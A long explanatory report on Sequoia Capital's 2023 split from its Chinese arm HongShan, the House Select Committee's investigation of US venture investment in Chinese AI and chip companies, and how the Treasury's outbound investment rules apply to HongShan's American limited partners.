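# Sequoia Capital's split from HongShan and US scrutiny of venture investment in Chinese AI

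## What was Sequoia China, and why did Sequoia split into three firms?

Sequoia Capital is an American venture capital firm that invests other people's money in young private companies in return for shares. Don Valentine founded it in California in 1972, and it was an early investor in Apple, Cisco, Google and Nvidia. From 2005 it also had a Chinese arm, Sequoia Capital China (Sequoia China), which backed ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and much of the rest of China's internet industry. In June 2023 Sequoia announced it would split into three independent firms. The Chinese arm became HongShan, which now mostly goes by HSG, and the arm for India and Southeast Asia became Peak XV Partners.

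At the time, the US government was preparing its first restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), or the Select Committee, was about to ask venture firms what they had funded in China. American pension funds and universities kept their money in Sequoia China's funds after the announcement, so the split did not end US scrutiny.

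### How a venture fund works

A venture firm raises money one fund at a time. General partners run each fund and choose its investments. Most of the money comes from outside investors, called limited partners or LPs, who have no say over individual deals. In *The CCP's Investors* (2024), the House Select Committee on the CCP lists university endowments, pension funds, family offices (which manage rich families' money), companies and individuals among the usual LPs. When a fund sells a holding at a profit, the LPs get most of the profit and the general partners keep a share, called the carry.

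For example, in May 2022 the board of MassPRIM, which manages about $100 billion in pensions for Massachusetts state employees and teachers, voted to put $150 million into Sequoia China, according to the Financial Times article *How US-China tensions shattered Sequoia's venture capital empire*. As a limited partner (LP), the pension fund would profit if Sequoia China's partners chose good investments, but it would have no say in which ones they chose.

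Funds in China raise either US dollars, largely from foreign LPs, or renminbi, largely from Chinese LPs. Some American firms set up renminbi funds to enter industries where China restricts foreign investment. Sequoia China ran both kinds, and Sequoia told the Select Committee that the renminbi funds had no American LPs. The committee still counted investments from both, because dollar and renminbi funds at the firms it examined often shared general partners, contacts and a brand name.

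### What tied Sequoia China to California

Sequoia entered China in 2005. A year later it entered India, where it bought a local firm, WestBridge Capital Partners. It put local investors in charge in both countries. Other Silicon Valley firms had tried sending their American partners abroad and failed, according to Axios's *Sequoia Capital splits up* (2023). Neil Shen, whom Asia Financial describes as a former entrepreneur and investment banker, has led the China business from the start.

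By 2023 Sequoia China had invested in more than 1,200 companies, including Alibaba, the delivery company Meituan and the online retailers JD.com and Pinduoduo. It managed $56 billion, compared with a little over $53 billion for Sequoia's business in the US and Europe and $9 billion for India and Southeast Asia, according to Hirsch (2023), in *Venture Capital Giant Sequoia Spins Off China and India Units*. But its dealmaking had slowed sharply, to 62 deals in the year to mid-2023 from 177 the year before, according to Quartz.

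Each of Sequoia's regional arms had its own investment committee, which alone decided which investments to make. In May 2023 Don Vieira, who ran Sequoia's Washington office, told the Select Committee's staff that the American partners took no part in Chinese decisions. Bloomberg reported in *Sequoia's split sends warning to US companies doing business in China* (2023) that the staff were mostly unconvinced, because the American firm still made money from its Chinese affiliate and the two ran compliance together.

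The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) described these links in a letter to Sequoia that October. Most importantly, roughly 20 percent of the carry from each deal, including Sequoia China's, went to the centre, which used it to pay senior general partners and common expenses. A compliance office in Menlo Park, California, also checked every deal against US law, and Sequoia's finance chief and legal counsel kept some authority over the foreign arms even after those arms had hired their own lawyers and accountants. The arms shared some back-office work and had a process for avoiding conflicting investments.

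The 20 percent may not have been a net transfer between regions. Sequoia told the Financial Times that each region would, over time, get back profits in proportion to what it had paid in, and Axios also heard that the flows were supposed to net to zero. By that account, the pool was closer to mutual insurance than to a levy on China. But partners in California did share in the rewards when a Chinese company went public, and Sequoia would not give precise details, so outsiders cannot check how closely the payments balanced.

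According to the committee, 60 to 70 percent of Sequoia China's limited partners were American for most of the firm's existence, and the share later fell to around 50 percent, a figure the committee asked Sequoia to confirm. These are shares of the number of investors, not of the money they invested. Similarly, the data firm PitchBook attributed about half of the $9 billion that Sequoia China raised in 2022 to US investors.

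Some ties were personal. Sequoia's partners put their own money into each other's regional funds through a side vehicle. Shen had brought one of Sequoia's global funds into Pinduoduo, and Doug Leone, who led the American firm until 2022, sold about $8 million of Pinduoduo shares. Shen also held the title of "steward" of Sequoia Capital as a whole.

### The announcement of June 2023

On 6 June 2023 Shen, Roelof Botha (Leone's successor) and Shailendra Singh, the head of the Indian arm, told their limited partners that the three businesses would become fully independent by 31 March 2024. The US and European business kept the Sequoia name. HongShan is the firm's existing Chinese name, 红杉 or "redwood", in Latin letters.

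Under the plan, Sequoia China would stop sharing profits with the other two firms, including future carry from funds it had already raised. The firms would also end central compliance, shared IT, finance and accounting, and their effort to avoid conflicting deals. Partners could keep their existing personal stakes in each other's funds but could not add new ones. Each firm could invest anywhere in the world unless its agreements with LPs forbade it, so Shen could now compete with Botha in California. This worried the Select Committee, which feared that HongShan would buy into Silicon Valley start-ups and take American technology back to China.

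Accounts differ on when the split took effect, partly because it happened in stages. *Making sense of Sequoia Capital's big breakup with China* (Sraders, 2023) reported that profit sharing and the central back office would end by the close of 2023, and that the brands would change by March 2024. In October 2023, the Select Committee gave March 2024 as the date for ending profit sharing too, but its February 2024 report dated the whole split to 2023. The technology news site The Information later reported that Sequoia had finished separating its IT, finance and accounting one month early. If "early" meant ahead of the year-end target, that was around the end of November 2023. The end of 2023 is therefore the best date for the operational separation, and March 2024 is the latest.

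### The reasons Sequoia gave

In a note to their limited partners, the three leaders wrote that the regional businesses had grown bigger and more different from each other, which made the central back office "more of a hindrance than an advantage". They also complained of confusion over the shared brand and conflicts between portfolios (Burroughs, 2023, *Sequoia shifts to independent partnerships, separate brands*).

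*The Split of Sequoia Capital* (Konrad 2023) draws on separate interviews with all three men and gives examples of these conflicts. Stripe, in the American portfolio, competed with Airwallex, in the Chinese one. An American company complained to Botha that a rival backed by Sequoia's Indian team was telling customers that it was Sequoia's big bet in the field. Another American company objected to an investment that Singh's team had made in India more than a year earlier, and the Indian arm has since sold its stake. Singh expected AI to make these conflicts worse. Sequoia's US fund already owned part of OpenAI, and he did not want objections from AI founders elsewhere to keep his team from investing in important companies in its own region. All three men denied that geopolitics was the specific catalyst for the split.

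The separation of the Indian arm is the best evidence for their version. No US restriction was aimed at Indian start-ups, so fear of the US government cannot by itself explain why Sequoia separated from its Indian arm too. Most of Konrad's examples are also about India. Peak XV (2023) gave the same reasons in its own announcement: diverging strategies, brand confusion and conflict. But an executive at another Silicon Valley fund told the Financial Times that China was the problem and India was "collateral damage". That is also plausible, since a central office built for three regions makes less sense once the largest has left.

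Peak XV has since done reasonably well, despite some internal trouble. It started with $2.5 billion still to invest, and later cut its last Sequoia-era fund from $2.85 billion to about $2.4 billion. In February 2026 it closed its first funds under the new name, worth $1.3 billion (Peak XV, *Three New Funds for Exceptional Founders in India, APAC and Beyond*, 2026). *Peak XV raises $1.3B, doubles down on AI* (Singh, 2026) reported that by then the firm managed more than $10 billion, had returned over $7 billion to investors since 2006, and was building a presence in the US. Three senior partners left during that fundraising. The firm described the first departure as a mutual decision in a statement carried by Outlook Business, while *Sequoia's Former India Unit Rocked by a Bitter Split* (Sriram, 2026) traced all three to a fight over power and profit shares. The dispute does not seem to have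 hurt returns. In September 2026, *Peak XV moves forward with its $2 bn exit path* (VCCircle, 2026) reported another year of large exits.

### How much was politics?

Much of the press did not believe Sequoia's explanation, or thought it was incomplete. The Financial Times blamed worsening relations between the US and China, while Axios called the tension a contributing factor rather than the primary driver. Clark and Oster of The Information had already argued in *Why Sequoia Capital Will Split From Star Chinese Partner*, one of their predictions for 2022, that geopolitics could end the relationship.

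American politics was affecting what Sequoia China bought most of a year before the split. In the summer of 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Sequoia set up an internal screen for national security risks in its affiliates' deals. (A Wall Street Journal report of February 2023, also available on the blog Tremendous (2023), puts the start in the autumn.) The screen covered quantum computing, chips and aerospace in China, but not AI or existing holdings. Sequoia China had made at least 20 investments in chip and related companies in 2021 and 2022, but between the start of the screening and the Journal's report, it made none in chip or quantum start-ups from its newest funds.

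Sequoia announced the split on 6 June 2023, before the formal government actions that people sometimes credit for it. The Select Committee sent its first letters to venture firms in July, President Biden signed the executive order on investment in China on 9 August, and the committee did not write to Sequoia until October. These actions cannot have caused the decision, although the expectation of them could have. Sequoia had met the committee's staff in May, and newspapers had been reporting on the coming order for months. In the week before the announcement, a Treasury official described the planned restrictions to a Senate committee.

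Other pressures had little to do with Washington. Two people close to Shen told the Financial Times that he had come to resent how much he believed China paid into the profit pool, and one said he had wanted independence for a long time. Another person, with direct knowledge of the arrangement, said the US and European business had paid in more overall. HongShan said the decision was collective and recent. The Chinese market was also turning away from dollar funds. *Sequoia Embraces China VC Localization Trend With Business Split, Industry Insiders Say* (Xu, 2023) reports that renminbi investments made up 78.6 percent of disclosed investment by value and 94.8 percent by number of deals in the first quarter of 2023. A more local firm could expect to do better in that market.

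"Complexity" and "politics" seem to overlap as explanations for the split, because part of the growing complexity was checking Chinese deals against American law.

The compliance office in Menlo Park reviewed all of those deals, and the law was about to get stricter. The three leaders also had little to gain from blaming politics for the split, since HongShan still needed American limited partners and had to operate under the Chinese government. Sequoia had tolerated overlapping portfolios for years. Those conflicts probably explain why it split three ways, and pressure from Washington probably explains much of why it did so in 2023, although Botha had become Sequoia's leader in 2022 and investors were rushing into AI at about the same time.

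Unlike Sequoia, GGV Capital, another Californian firm with a large Chinese business, announced its split after the Select Committee's letters and the executive order. It received one of the letters in July 2023, the executive order followed in August, and on 21 September GGV said it would divide into an American firm and an Asian one with headquarters in Singapore. It mentioned only a "highly complex" operating environment, and declined to comment when Toh asked whether the executive order or wider tensions had played a part (*Another top Silicon Valley investor is splitting off its China business*). The Information tied the move to scrutiny from lawmakers.

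GGV also had more to separate than Sequoia did. Sequoia China raised its own funds, but GGV had never raised a dollar fund just for China. It invested there from global funds, so the same American money paid for deals in both countries. Only its renminbi funds were separate, under the name Jiyuan Capital. GGV had begun to divide before the committee wrote to it. AVCJ noted that, according to a regulatory filing from February 2023, the firm had already split one of its strategies into American and Asian vehicles while keeping its flagship fund whole. Seven months later, after the inquiry had opened and the order had been signed, GGV gave up operating as a single firm.

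## What did the House Select Committee investigate, and what did it find?

The House of Representatives created the Select Committee in January 2023 to study China's Communist Party and its competition with the United States. The committee can investigate and recommend policy, but it cannot write laws. Its first chairman, Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, ran the venture capital investigation jointly with Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois and the ranking member (the most senior member from the minority party).

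### The letters to the five firms

On 18 July 2023 Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi wrote to GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Walden International and Qualcomm Ventures, the chip company's investment arm. The firms had until 1 August to answer, according to *Congressional panel probes US firms' investments in China*. The lawmakers chose the four firms because public data put them among the leading American investors in Chinese AI, according to the House Select Committee on China (2024).

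Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had already studied American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Winston & Strawn's *Congress Ramps Up Investigations of US Venture Capital Firms* (2023) summarises their findings. Most investment in these companies came from Chinese investors. The researchers doubted that screening American investment would have a "long-term crippling effect" on Chinese AI, but thought the intangible benefits of American investment needed a closer look.

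On 18 October the House Select Committee on the CCP also wrote to Sequoia, giving it two weeks to respond. The committee asked for the name of every Chinese company working on AI, chips or quantum computing that Sequoia or Sequoia China had backed since 2010, with the date and size of each investment. It asked why Sequoia had invested, which risks it had considered, what advice it had given, and how far the Chinese state and the Communist Party were involved in each company. It also asked Sequoia to name Sequoia China's American limited partners, say how much each had invested, and explain what it would do if the US government put one of its companies on a sanctions or trade restriction list.

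### How the committee counted

The House Select Committee on China published *The CCP's Investors* on 8 February 2024. Each firm had identified its investments in Chinese AI and chips and given details about a smaller set, and the committee had interviewed senior executives at several firms. It filled gaps in this information using Chinese news reports, company websites and records of Chinese government contracts. The committee reviewed documents on hundreds of investments, according to its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation Findings on American Venture Capital* (2024).

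Some of the methods the House Select Committee on the CCP used greatly affect its totals. In AI, it looked mostly for companies with ties to the Chinese military or to repression, especially of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. In chips, it counted every company because it believed any investment in the Chinese chip industry helps China against the US. It converted renminbi investments into dollars at the exchange rate on the date of the first investment.

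The committee called companies "blacklisted" if they were on any of several US government lists, which have different effects. The most common is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations on it. Ji's *China tech* gives the example of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has needed a special licence to buy American tools since the department added it to the list in 2020. But being on the Entity List does not by itself stop Americans from investing in a company, which was the committee's main complaint.

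### What the five firms had funded

Together the five firms had invested at least $3 billion, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. More than $1.9 billion of that went to AI companies with ties to the military, surveillance or human rights abuses, and more than $1 billion went to over 150 chip companies. (The committee's press release puts the chip figure at $1.2 billion.)

Most of the AI money came from Sequoia. The committee's AI tables, leaving out a separate one for generative AI, add up to about $1.92 billion, and Sequoia China accounts for roughly $1.75 billion of it. These are its main investments, as they stood when the committee published:

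| Company | Business | Amount | First investment | Entity List | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Social media | $1.411 billion, together with Sequoia Capital | March 2014 | No | None reported |
| 4Paradigm | AI software | $81 million | March 2015 | March 2023 | None |
| Qihoo 360 | Cybersecurity | $48 million | 2006 | June 2020 | Dollar stake in June 2015, renminbi stake in part |
| DJI | Drones | $36 million | August 2014 | December 2020 | 2019 and 2021 |
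| BGI Tech | Genomics | $32 million | 2013 | March 2023 | November 2020 |
| Moonshot AI | Generative AI | $30 million | March 2023 | No | None reported |
| Yitu | Facial recognition, AI chips | $20 million | June 2014 | October 2019 | Dollar stake not sold |
| DeepGlint | Image recognition | $15 million | April 2014 | July 2021 | Spring and summer 2023 |

Some of these companies worked directly for the army or the police. 4Paradigm had a contract to provide the army's Armored Forces Academy with software for command decisions. After Sequoia China's early investment, DeepGlint founded a laboratory with the police in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, and built software that can detect Uyghurs. The case against ByteDance, whose board included Neil Shen, was mostly about propaganda and data. The company had agreed to help the Chinese police ministry improve its public image, and its employees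 in China had repeatedly looked at private data about American TikTok users.

The most damaging evidence came from other firms' internal memos. Walden invested about $66 million in Intellifusion, a facial recognition company, and its memo listed the company's expansion into Xinjiang as a "pro". A GGV memo from November 2018 favorably described the sales of Megvii, another facial recognition company, to the police ministry and did not list possible abuse as a risk. GGV told the committee that it had not known of any abuse and that Megvii's share prospectus had described its technology as being for "civil purposes".

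### How well the figures hold up

ByteDance makes up about 73 percent of the AI total. Without it, the five firms' AI investments come to a little over $500 million over about twenty years. Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Say Sequoia, Other VC Firms Fueled China's Tech Rise* (2024) reported that almost two-thirds of the $3 billion had gone to AI companies that supported the military and enabled human rights abuses. Without ByteDance, AI's share of the total falls to about a third.

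The committee also used a broad definition of AI. Its total includes drones (DJI), genomics (BGI) and rockets (LandSpace and i-Space), and Sequoia China's stakes in those four companies alone come to about $105 million. The committee found only $32 million in generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT. All of it came from Sequoia China, which put $30 million into Moonshot AI and about $2 million into Surreal, a maker of deepfake videos that later moved to Los Angeles and became HeyGen. The figure is small partly because the industry was so young; Moonshot only started in 2023. But it means the report is a poor guide to how much American money went into Chinese chatbots.

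The military ties also vary widely in strength. LandSpace had a strong one, a contract with the Central Military Commission. HAI Robotics, which makes warehouse robots, is the largest item, at $48 million, in the committee's table of unlisted companies that support the military or its contractors. The evidence against it is that it sought a contract with a state-owned aerospace group, signed an agreement with Megvii, and seems to have supplied a warehouse owned by the Xinjiang government.

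Walden made up most of the chip total, which is imprecise because the firm reported most of its roughly 140 chip investments as ranges. The House Select Committee on the CCP could only value those investments at between $833 million and $2.246 billion, with a midpoint of more than $1.5 billion. Only about $189 million of the chip money went to companies that the committee tied to the military or to other serious security concerns. In October 2023, the committee had accused Sequoia China of making as many as 40 chip investments since 2020, but it later gave a dollar figure for only one, about $13 million in Fujian Deer Technology, a chemicals company.

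Much of the money was probably not American, since according to Sequoia the renminbi funds had no American limited partners. About $76 million of the $81 million invested in 4Paradigm was in renminbi, as was all the money for HAI Robotics and LandSpace and most of the money for Qihoo 360 and Yitu. Excluding ByteDance, at least two-thirds of what the committee counted as Sequoia China's AI investment was in renminbi.

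The timing of the investments also weakens the committee's criticism. The Commerce Department added Yitu to its Entity List five years after Sequoia China first invested, 4Paradigm after eight years and Qihoo 360 after fourteen. Sequoia China had already sold BGI Tech when the department listed that company. In most cases the committee gives only the date of the first investment, so some later investments may have come closer to the listings. Sequoia China also kept its stakes in 4Paradigm and Yitu, though such stakes can be hard to sell. GGV, for example, struggled to find buyers for its Megvii shares. Timing is a weaker defense for Walden, which put $35 million into SJSemi, a chip company with ties to SMIC, about a year after SJSemi joined the Entity List.

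The committee's short summary is less reliable than the full report. For example, the summary says American venture money financed chips for Phytium, whose technology has helped the Chinese military research hypersonic weapons. In the full report, the connection is GGV's investment of between $5 million and $10 million in another company, RT-Thread, which called Phytium a "chip partner". The summary also attributes AI for autonomous weapons to 4Paradigm, while the full report describes software for command decisions.

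### The committee's case for its figures

The House Select Committee on the CCP answered some of these objections. Dollar and renminbi funds overlapped, so a Chinese start-up could get American know-how without American money. At least three GGV partners, for instance, worked across both kinds of fund. This overlap is a good reason to investigate the renminbi deals, but the $3 billion figure is about money, and the overlap does not make the renminbi funds' money American.

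The committee thought expertise mattered as much as capital. Its best example is Lip-Bu Tan, Walden's founder, who sat on SMIC's board from 2001 to 2018. Tan also said he had advised AMEC, a Chinese maker of chipmaking equipment, on strategy, introduced it to new shareholders and helped it find customers. Similarly, Doug Leone of Sequoia reportedly pressed US officials in 2020 to find a way for TikTok to keep operating in America. It is hard to tell how much difference such help made. Many of these companies also had money from the Chinese state. SMIC received billions of dollars from the state and about $52 million from Walden.

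The committee also argued that its $3 billion total was far too low, since it had examined only five firms, two technologies and one type of investor. One of the smaller funds had put more than $700 million into Chinese chips and AI since 2010, and most of that does not appear among the companies the committee named. Total American investment in Chinese technology was therefore surely higher. But the committee chose these firms because they were unusually active in China, so scaling up their figures would not give a good estimate for the whole industry.

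### The firms' defence, and pressure from China

The firms' main defence was that the US government had wanted them to invest. GGV described "an era of optimism lasting about 15 years", and Sequoia said that it had entered China when US policy encouraged businesses to do so. The House Select Committee on the CCP largely agreed, writing that the government had encouraged investment in the belief that closer economic ties would make China more liberal. This is a good defence of Sequoia China's 2006 investment in Qihoo 360, but a much weaker one of Walden's October 2021 investment in SJSemi, because the government had by then made its view of the company clear.

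Several firms also told the committee they were afraid to cooperate. One said its staff in China were "scared to death" of handing over even basic information about its funds. Another said the Chinese government was "actively pressuring" venture firms not to help, and that its limited partners and portfolio companies had also urged it not to cooperate. Shortly before the investigation began, the Chinese authorities told a senior employee of one firm not to leave the country. The committee did not name these firms, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. It did name GSR, which at first refused to share anything about its renminbi investments and later withheld exact amounts for a few companies, citing Chinese data privacy rules. That is one reason some entries in the committee's tables are marked "unknown".

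### What the committee recommended

The House Select Committee on the CCP asked Congress for a general ban on American investment in Chinese companies on any of nine US government lists, including the Entity List, and in those companies' parents and subsidiaries. It also asked for restrictions on whole sectors, including many of the technologies that the White House considers critical and many that China's government has said it wants to dominate.

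A ban based on lists would have stopped few of Sequoia China's investments, because the companies were not on any list when it first invested. The committee noted that venture firms invest early in a company's life, and that a start-up may begin working for the military only after it has grown. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in that committee's *McCaul Supports China Select Committee Report on U.S. Companies* that sanctions could not solve this problem, and promoted his own bill to restrict investment by sector.

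The committee also doubted that Sequoia's split would keep American money out of these companies, since American institutions could still invest in HongShan.

### What the committee has done since

Gallagher announced that he would leave Congress in April 2024, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over as chairman, according to Mayer Brown's *House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party Releases Findings* (2024). That September, Moolenaar called a law on investment in China "probably our No. 1 priority right now", as quoted in California Insider's *House Committee on China Aims to Restrict US Funding to CCP*. Congress passed such a law, the COINS Act, in December 2025.

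Since then the committee has mostly tried to widen the law. In February 2026 Moolenaar and other lawmakers asked the Treasury to cover biotechnology as well, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Leads Effort Urging Treasury to Block U.S. Capital* (2026). The committee announced that he wrote to the Treasury again in May, asking it to make biotechnology a prohibited technology.

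Walden's investments came up again after Intel made Tan its chief executive in March 2025. That August, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about Tan's ties to Chinese chip companies (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton to Intel*, 2025), and Fortune (2025) mentioned the committee's letter to Walden from two years earlier.

The committee has not published a comparable investigation of venture firms since. None of the ten reports it announced between March and October 2026 is about venture capital. The closest is *Bankrolling Beijing* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), for which Moolenaar subpoenaed JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America over their work on the Hong Kong share offering of CATL, which the US government had designated a Chinese military company. In AI, the committee has turned to American companies that use Chinese models. In November 2026 it published a joint report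 on them with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), after requesting documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of the coding tool Cursor.

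## What do the US outbound investment rules restrict, and do they reach American money in HongShan?

The outbound rules forbid Americans from making some investments in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies, and require them to report others to the Treasury. The rules apply to "US persons". HongShan is an independent foreign firm and not a US person, so they don't restrict which Chinese AI companies it can back. But they do apply to its American limited partners. A US pension fund that puts more than $2 million into a new HongShan fund may break the law if HongShan then makes a prohibited investment, unless HongShan has promised to keep the pension fund's money out of such deals.

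### The committee's argument

In its October 2023 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP called Sequoia's split "a step in the right direction" because Chinese companies would probably get less American expertise, but it was more worried about money. The Treasury was about to restrict investments by US persons, and the committee thought the restrictions would have covered Sequoia China because of its ties to Sequoia. As a foreign firm, HongShan could make the same investments without creating legal trouble for Sequoia, and it could drop the security screen that Sequoia had set up in 2022. American institutions, still the largest source of its capital, could continue to fund it. The committee concluded that the rules would have to cover limited partners' investments in funds as well as the funds' investments in companies.

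The committee was right that HongShan's own deals would fall outside the rules, but it is less clear that the split is the reason. Under the final rules, an American firm is responsible for a foreign entity only if it controls that entity, for instance by holding most of the votes or acting as its general partner or investment adviser. Sequoia shared profits and a compliance office with Sequoia China, but the Chinese partners chose the deals. Whether the rules would have covered the old arrangement depends on who legally controlled Sequoia China's general partner, which the committee did not specify in its letter.

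### How the Treasury decided what to do about LPs

President Biden signed Executive Order 14105 on 9 August 2023. It declared a national emergency over China's development of sensitive technologies and directed the Treasury to write the rules. The Treasury's first outline, published the same day, would have exempted purely passive LPs whose investments were below a limit still to be set. When the committee wrote its letter two months later, the Treasury had not yet settled which LPs the rules would cover.

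In June 2024 the Treasury proposed two possible limits. One would have exempted passive LPs that supplied no more than half of a fund's assets, and the other would have exempted any LP that committed no more than $1 million. These would have had very different effects. MassPRIM, the Massachusetts pension fund, voted in 2022 to put $150 million into Sequoia China, which was under 2 percent of what Sequoia China raised that year but 150 times the dollar limit.

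Investors preferred the first version, and no commenter preferred the second, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's final rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024). One commenter found that 255 of a random sample of 400 LP investments were above $1 million. Others warned that foreign LPs would replace American ones.

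The Treasury chose the dollar limit anyway and doubled it to $2 million. It argued that a limit based on an LP's share of the fund would let very large American investments through, and that much of this money could end up in restricted companies. It also thought that a Chinese start-up could gain legitimacy and raise more money through its connection to a well-known American institution, even if the institution only provided money. To keep large institutions from losing access to foreign funds altogether, the Treasury added a second exception for LPs with a binding assurance about how the fund would use their money.

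### Who and what the rules cover

The final rules took effect on 2 January 2025. They define a US person as any American citizen or permanent resident, wherever they live; any entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches; and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese partner at HongShan is therefore a US person while working from an office in California.

The rules apply when a US person invests in a "covered foreign person", usually a company that works on one of the listed technologies and is based in China, organised under Chinese law or at least half owned by Chinese persons. Hong Kong and Macau count as China. A company elsewhere can also be covered if it has a stake in such a business and that business accounts for most of its revenue, income or spending.

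The rules prohibit some of these investments. Others are notifiable, meaning the investor can go ahead but must file a report within 30 days of closing the deal. Nearly all covered quantum investments are prohibited, while AI and chip investments are split between the two categories, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026). Shares already trading on a stock exchange are generally exempt.

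The rules also partly address the committee's complaint that Americans could still invest in companies on the Entity List. An investment that would otherwise be notifiable is prohibited if the company is on that list. Yitu, the facial recognition company, is on the list, so a new American investment in it would probably now be illegal.

The rules are looser once an investment has been made. Beforehand, an investor has to make reasonable inquiries and can't ignore a high probability that a start-up will move into restricted work. But if the start-up later does so and the investor had no reason to expect it, the investor doesn't have to sell its stake or monitor the company. The rules apply again only if the investor puts in more money.

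### The AI tests

The US outbound investment rules can restrict an investment in an AI developer because of what its system is for or how much computation was used to train it.

| Test | Notifiable | Prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, or government intelligence or mass surveillance | The developer designed the system for such a use, among others | The developer designed the system only for such a use, or intends it for one |
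| Other uses | The developer intends the system for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (breaking into computers to find their weaknesses) or control of robots | None |
| Training compute | More than 10²³ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA |

Training compute is usually easy to estimate if the developer has published the size of the model and its training data. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses for that token), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. So compute is roughly 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

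For example, Moonshot AI, one of Sequoia China's investments, trained its Kimi K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. The calculation is:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 30 times the threshold for notification and less than a third of the one for prohibition. It is above the biological threshold, but that doesn't apply because Kimi K2 is a general language model. On compute alone, an American could therefore invest in Moonshot, which developed Kimi K2, and report it afterwards. The answer would change if Moonshot intended the model for military use, were added to the Entity List or trained a model with more than three times as much compute. The estimate excludes any training after the main run.

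### Four cases

According to Reed Smith's *Outbound investment rules expanded*, the rules cover an American limited partner's (LP's) stake in a foreign fund if the LP knows when it invests that the fund is likely to back Chinese companies in the restricted sectors, and the fund then makes an investment that the rules would cover if an American made it. An American LP in a foreign HongShan fund that invests in Chinese AI would find it hard to deny knowing this, given HongShan's record.

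The rules exempt payments on old, binding commitments. Limited partners promise a fund a set amount, and the fund calls for it over several years as it finds companies to invest in. The Treasury's 2024 proposal set the cut-off for exempt commitments at the date of the executive order, so a commitment made in 2022 would qualify. An endowment could thus send money to the fund in 2026, and the fund could spend it on a company that the endowment would not be allowed to invest in directly. This is a large gap in HongShan's case, because so much of the money that Sequoia China raised in 2022 was American.

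A new commitment of $1.5 million is below the $2 million limit, so the LP can invest without an assurance and has nothing to report, whatever the fund buys. The exception is useful to rich families and small foundations but nearly irrelevant to big pension funds.

If a limited partner (LP) makes a new $50 million commitment to a fund and the fund makes a prohibited investment, the LP has indirectly made one too. The LP can avoid this by getting a binding promise, before investing, that the fund won't use the LP's money for restricted deals. If the promise covers both prohibited and notifiable deals, the whole commitment is exempt, whatever its size. If it covers only prohibited deals, the LP must still report each notifiable deal the fund makes.

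But the promise doesn't stop the fund from making the deal. Say the fund wants to put $20 million into a company that builds AI for the Chinese army. The American LP supplied 5 percent of the fund, so its share would normally be $1 million. Because of the promise, the other LPs pay that $1 million instead. The company still gets its $20 million, and the American LP gives up its share of any profit.

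The fund can then use more of the American money for unrestricted companies and save the other LPs' money for restricted ones. Even if Americans with assurances had supplied half of the fund, the other half could still pay for up to $500 million of restricted deals, before fees. One commenter told the Treasury that the assurance would be a loophole unless it covered all of the fund's money. The Treasury replied, in effect, that the American's money wouldn't reach the restricted company, and that an LP with no stake in a company has little reason to help it. That seems right about help such as introductions and advice, but it is less convincing about money, because American capital still makes the fund bigger. The LP's reputation also still helps the firm that runs the fund.

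**An American employee.** A US citizen who works at the fund remains a US person, even in Beijing. US persons may not "knowingly direct" a foreign firm's deal if the deal would be prohibited for an American, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. This restricts partners who vote on investments but has much less effect on junior analysts, who have no say in the decision. An American partner can comply by recusing themselves, and colleagues who aren't US persons can then approve the deal. Under the current rules, an American partner can also approve a notifiable deal without reporting it.

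The final rules cover LPs, as the committee had wanted, so a large American institution can no longer join a new HongShan fund and ignore what the fund buys. But old commitments and the assurances still let American money stay in funds that make restricted investments.

### Enforcement so far

The Treasury received about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture firms, asset managers, investment banks and individuals, among others. That is about 57 a year, far fewer than the 318 transactions a year the Treasury assumed when it estimated the cost of the rules. The Treasury deliberately made that estimate high by doubling the average in its data and then raising the result by half. The estimate also included deals that are now prohibited, which should not appear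 in the notifications. But 57 is only about half of even the original average. Investors may have given up on Chinese AI and chips, or some may not be reporting their deals, but we can't tell which from the number of notifications.

The Treasury has announced one penalty under the rules, for a small deal. On 19 April 2025, a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the investment, and the Treasury fined it $200,000, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty for Violation of the Outbound Investment Security* (2026) reports that the Treasury issued the penalty in July 2026 and announced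 it on 7 October.

The fine was more than twice the value of the investment, but it could have been higher. FTI Consulting's *Rethinking Outbound Investment Compliance* puts the maximum civil penalty at roughly $370,000 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited holding, and the Justice Department can bring criminal charges.

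Amidi had to report the deal because it controlled the Chinese fund. If the fund had been independent, like HongShan, there would have been no American parent to fine. An American limited partner might have had to report the deal, but only if it had invested more than $2 million in the fund, was not paying a commitment made before the rules took effect, and had no assurance that its money would be kept out of notifiable deals.

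### The COINS Act

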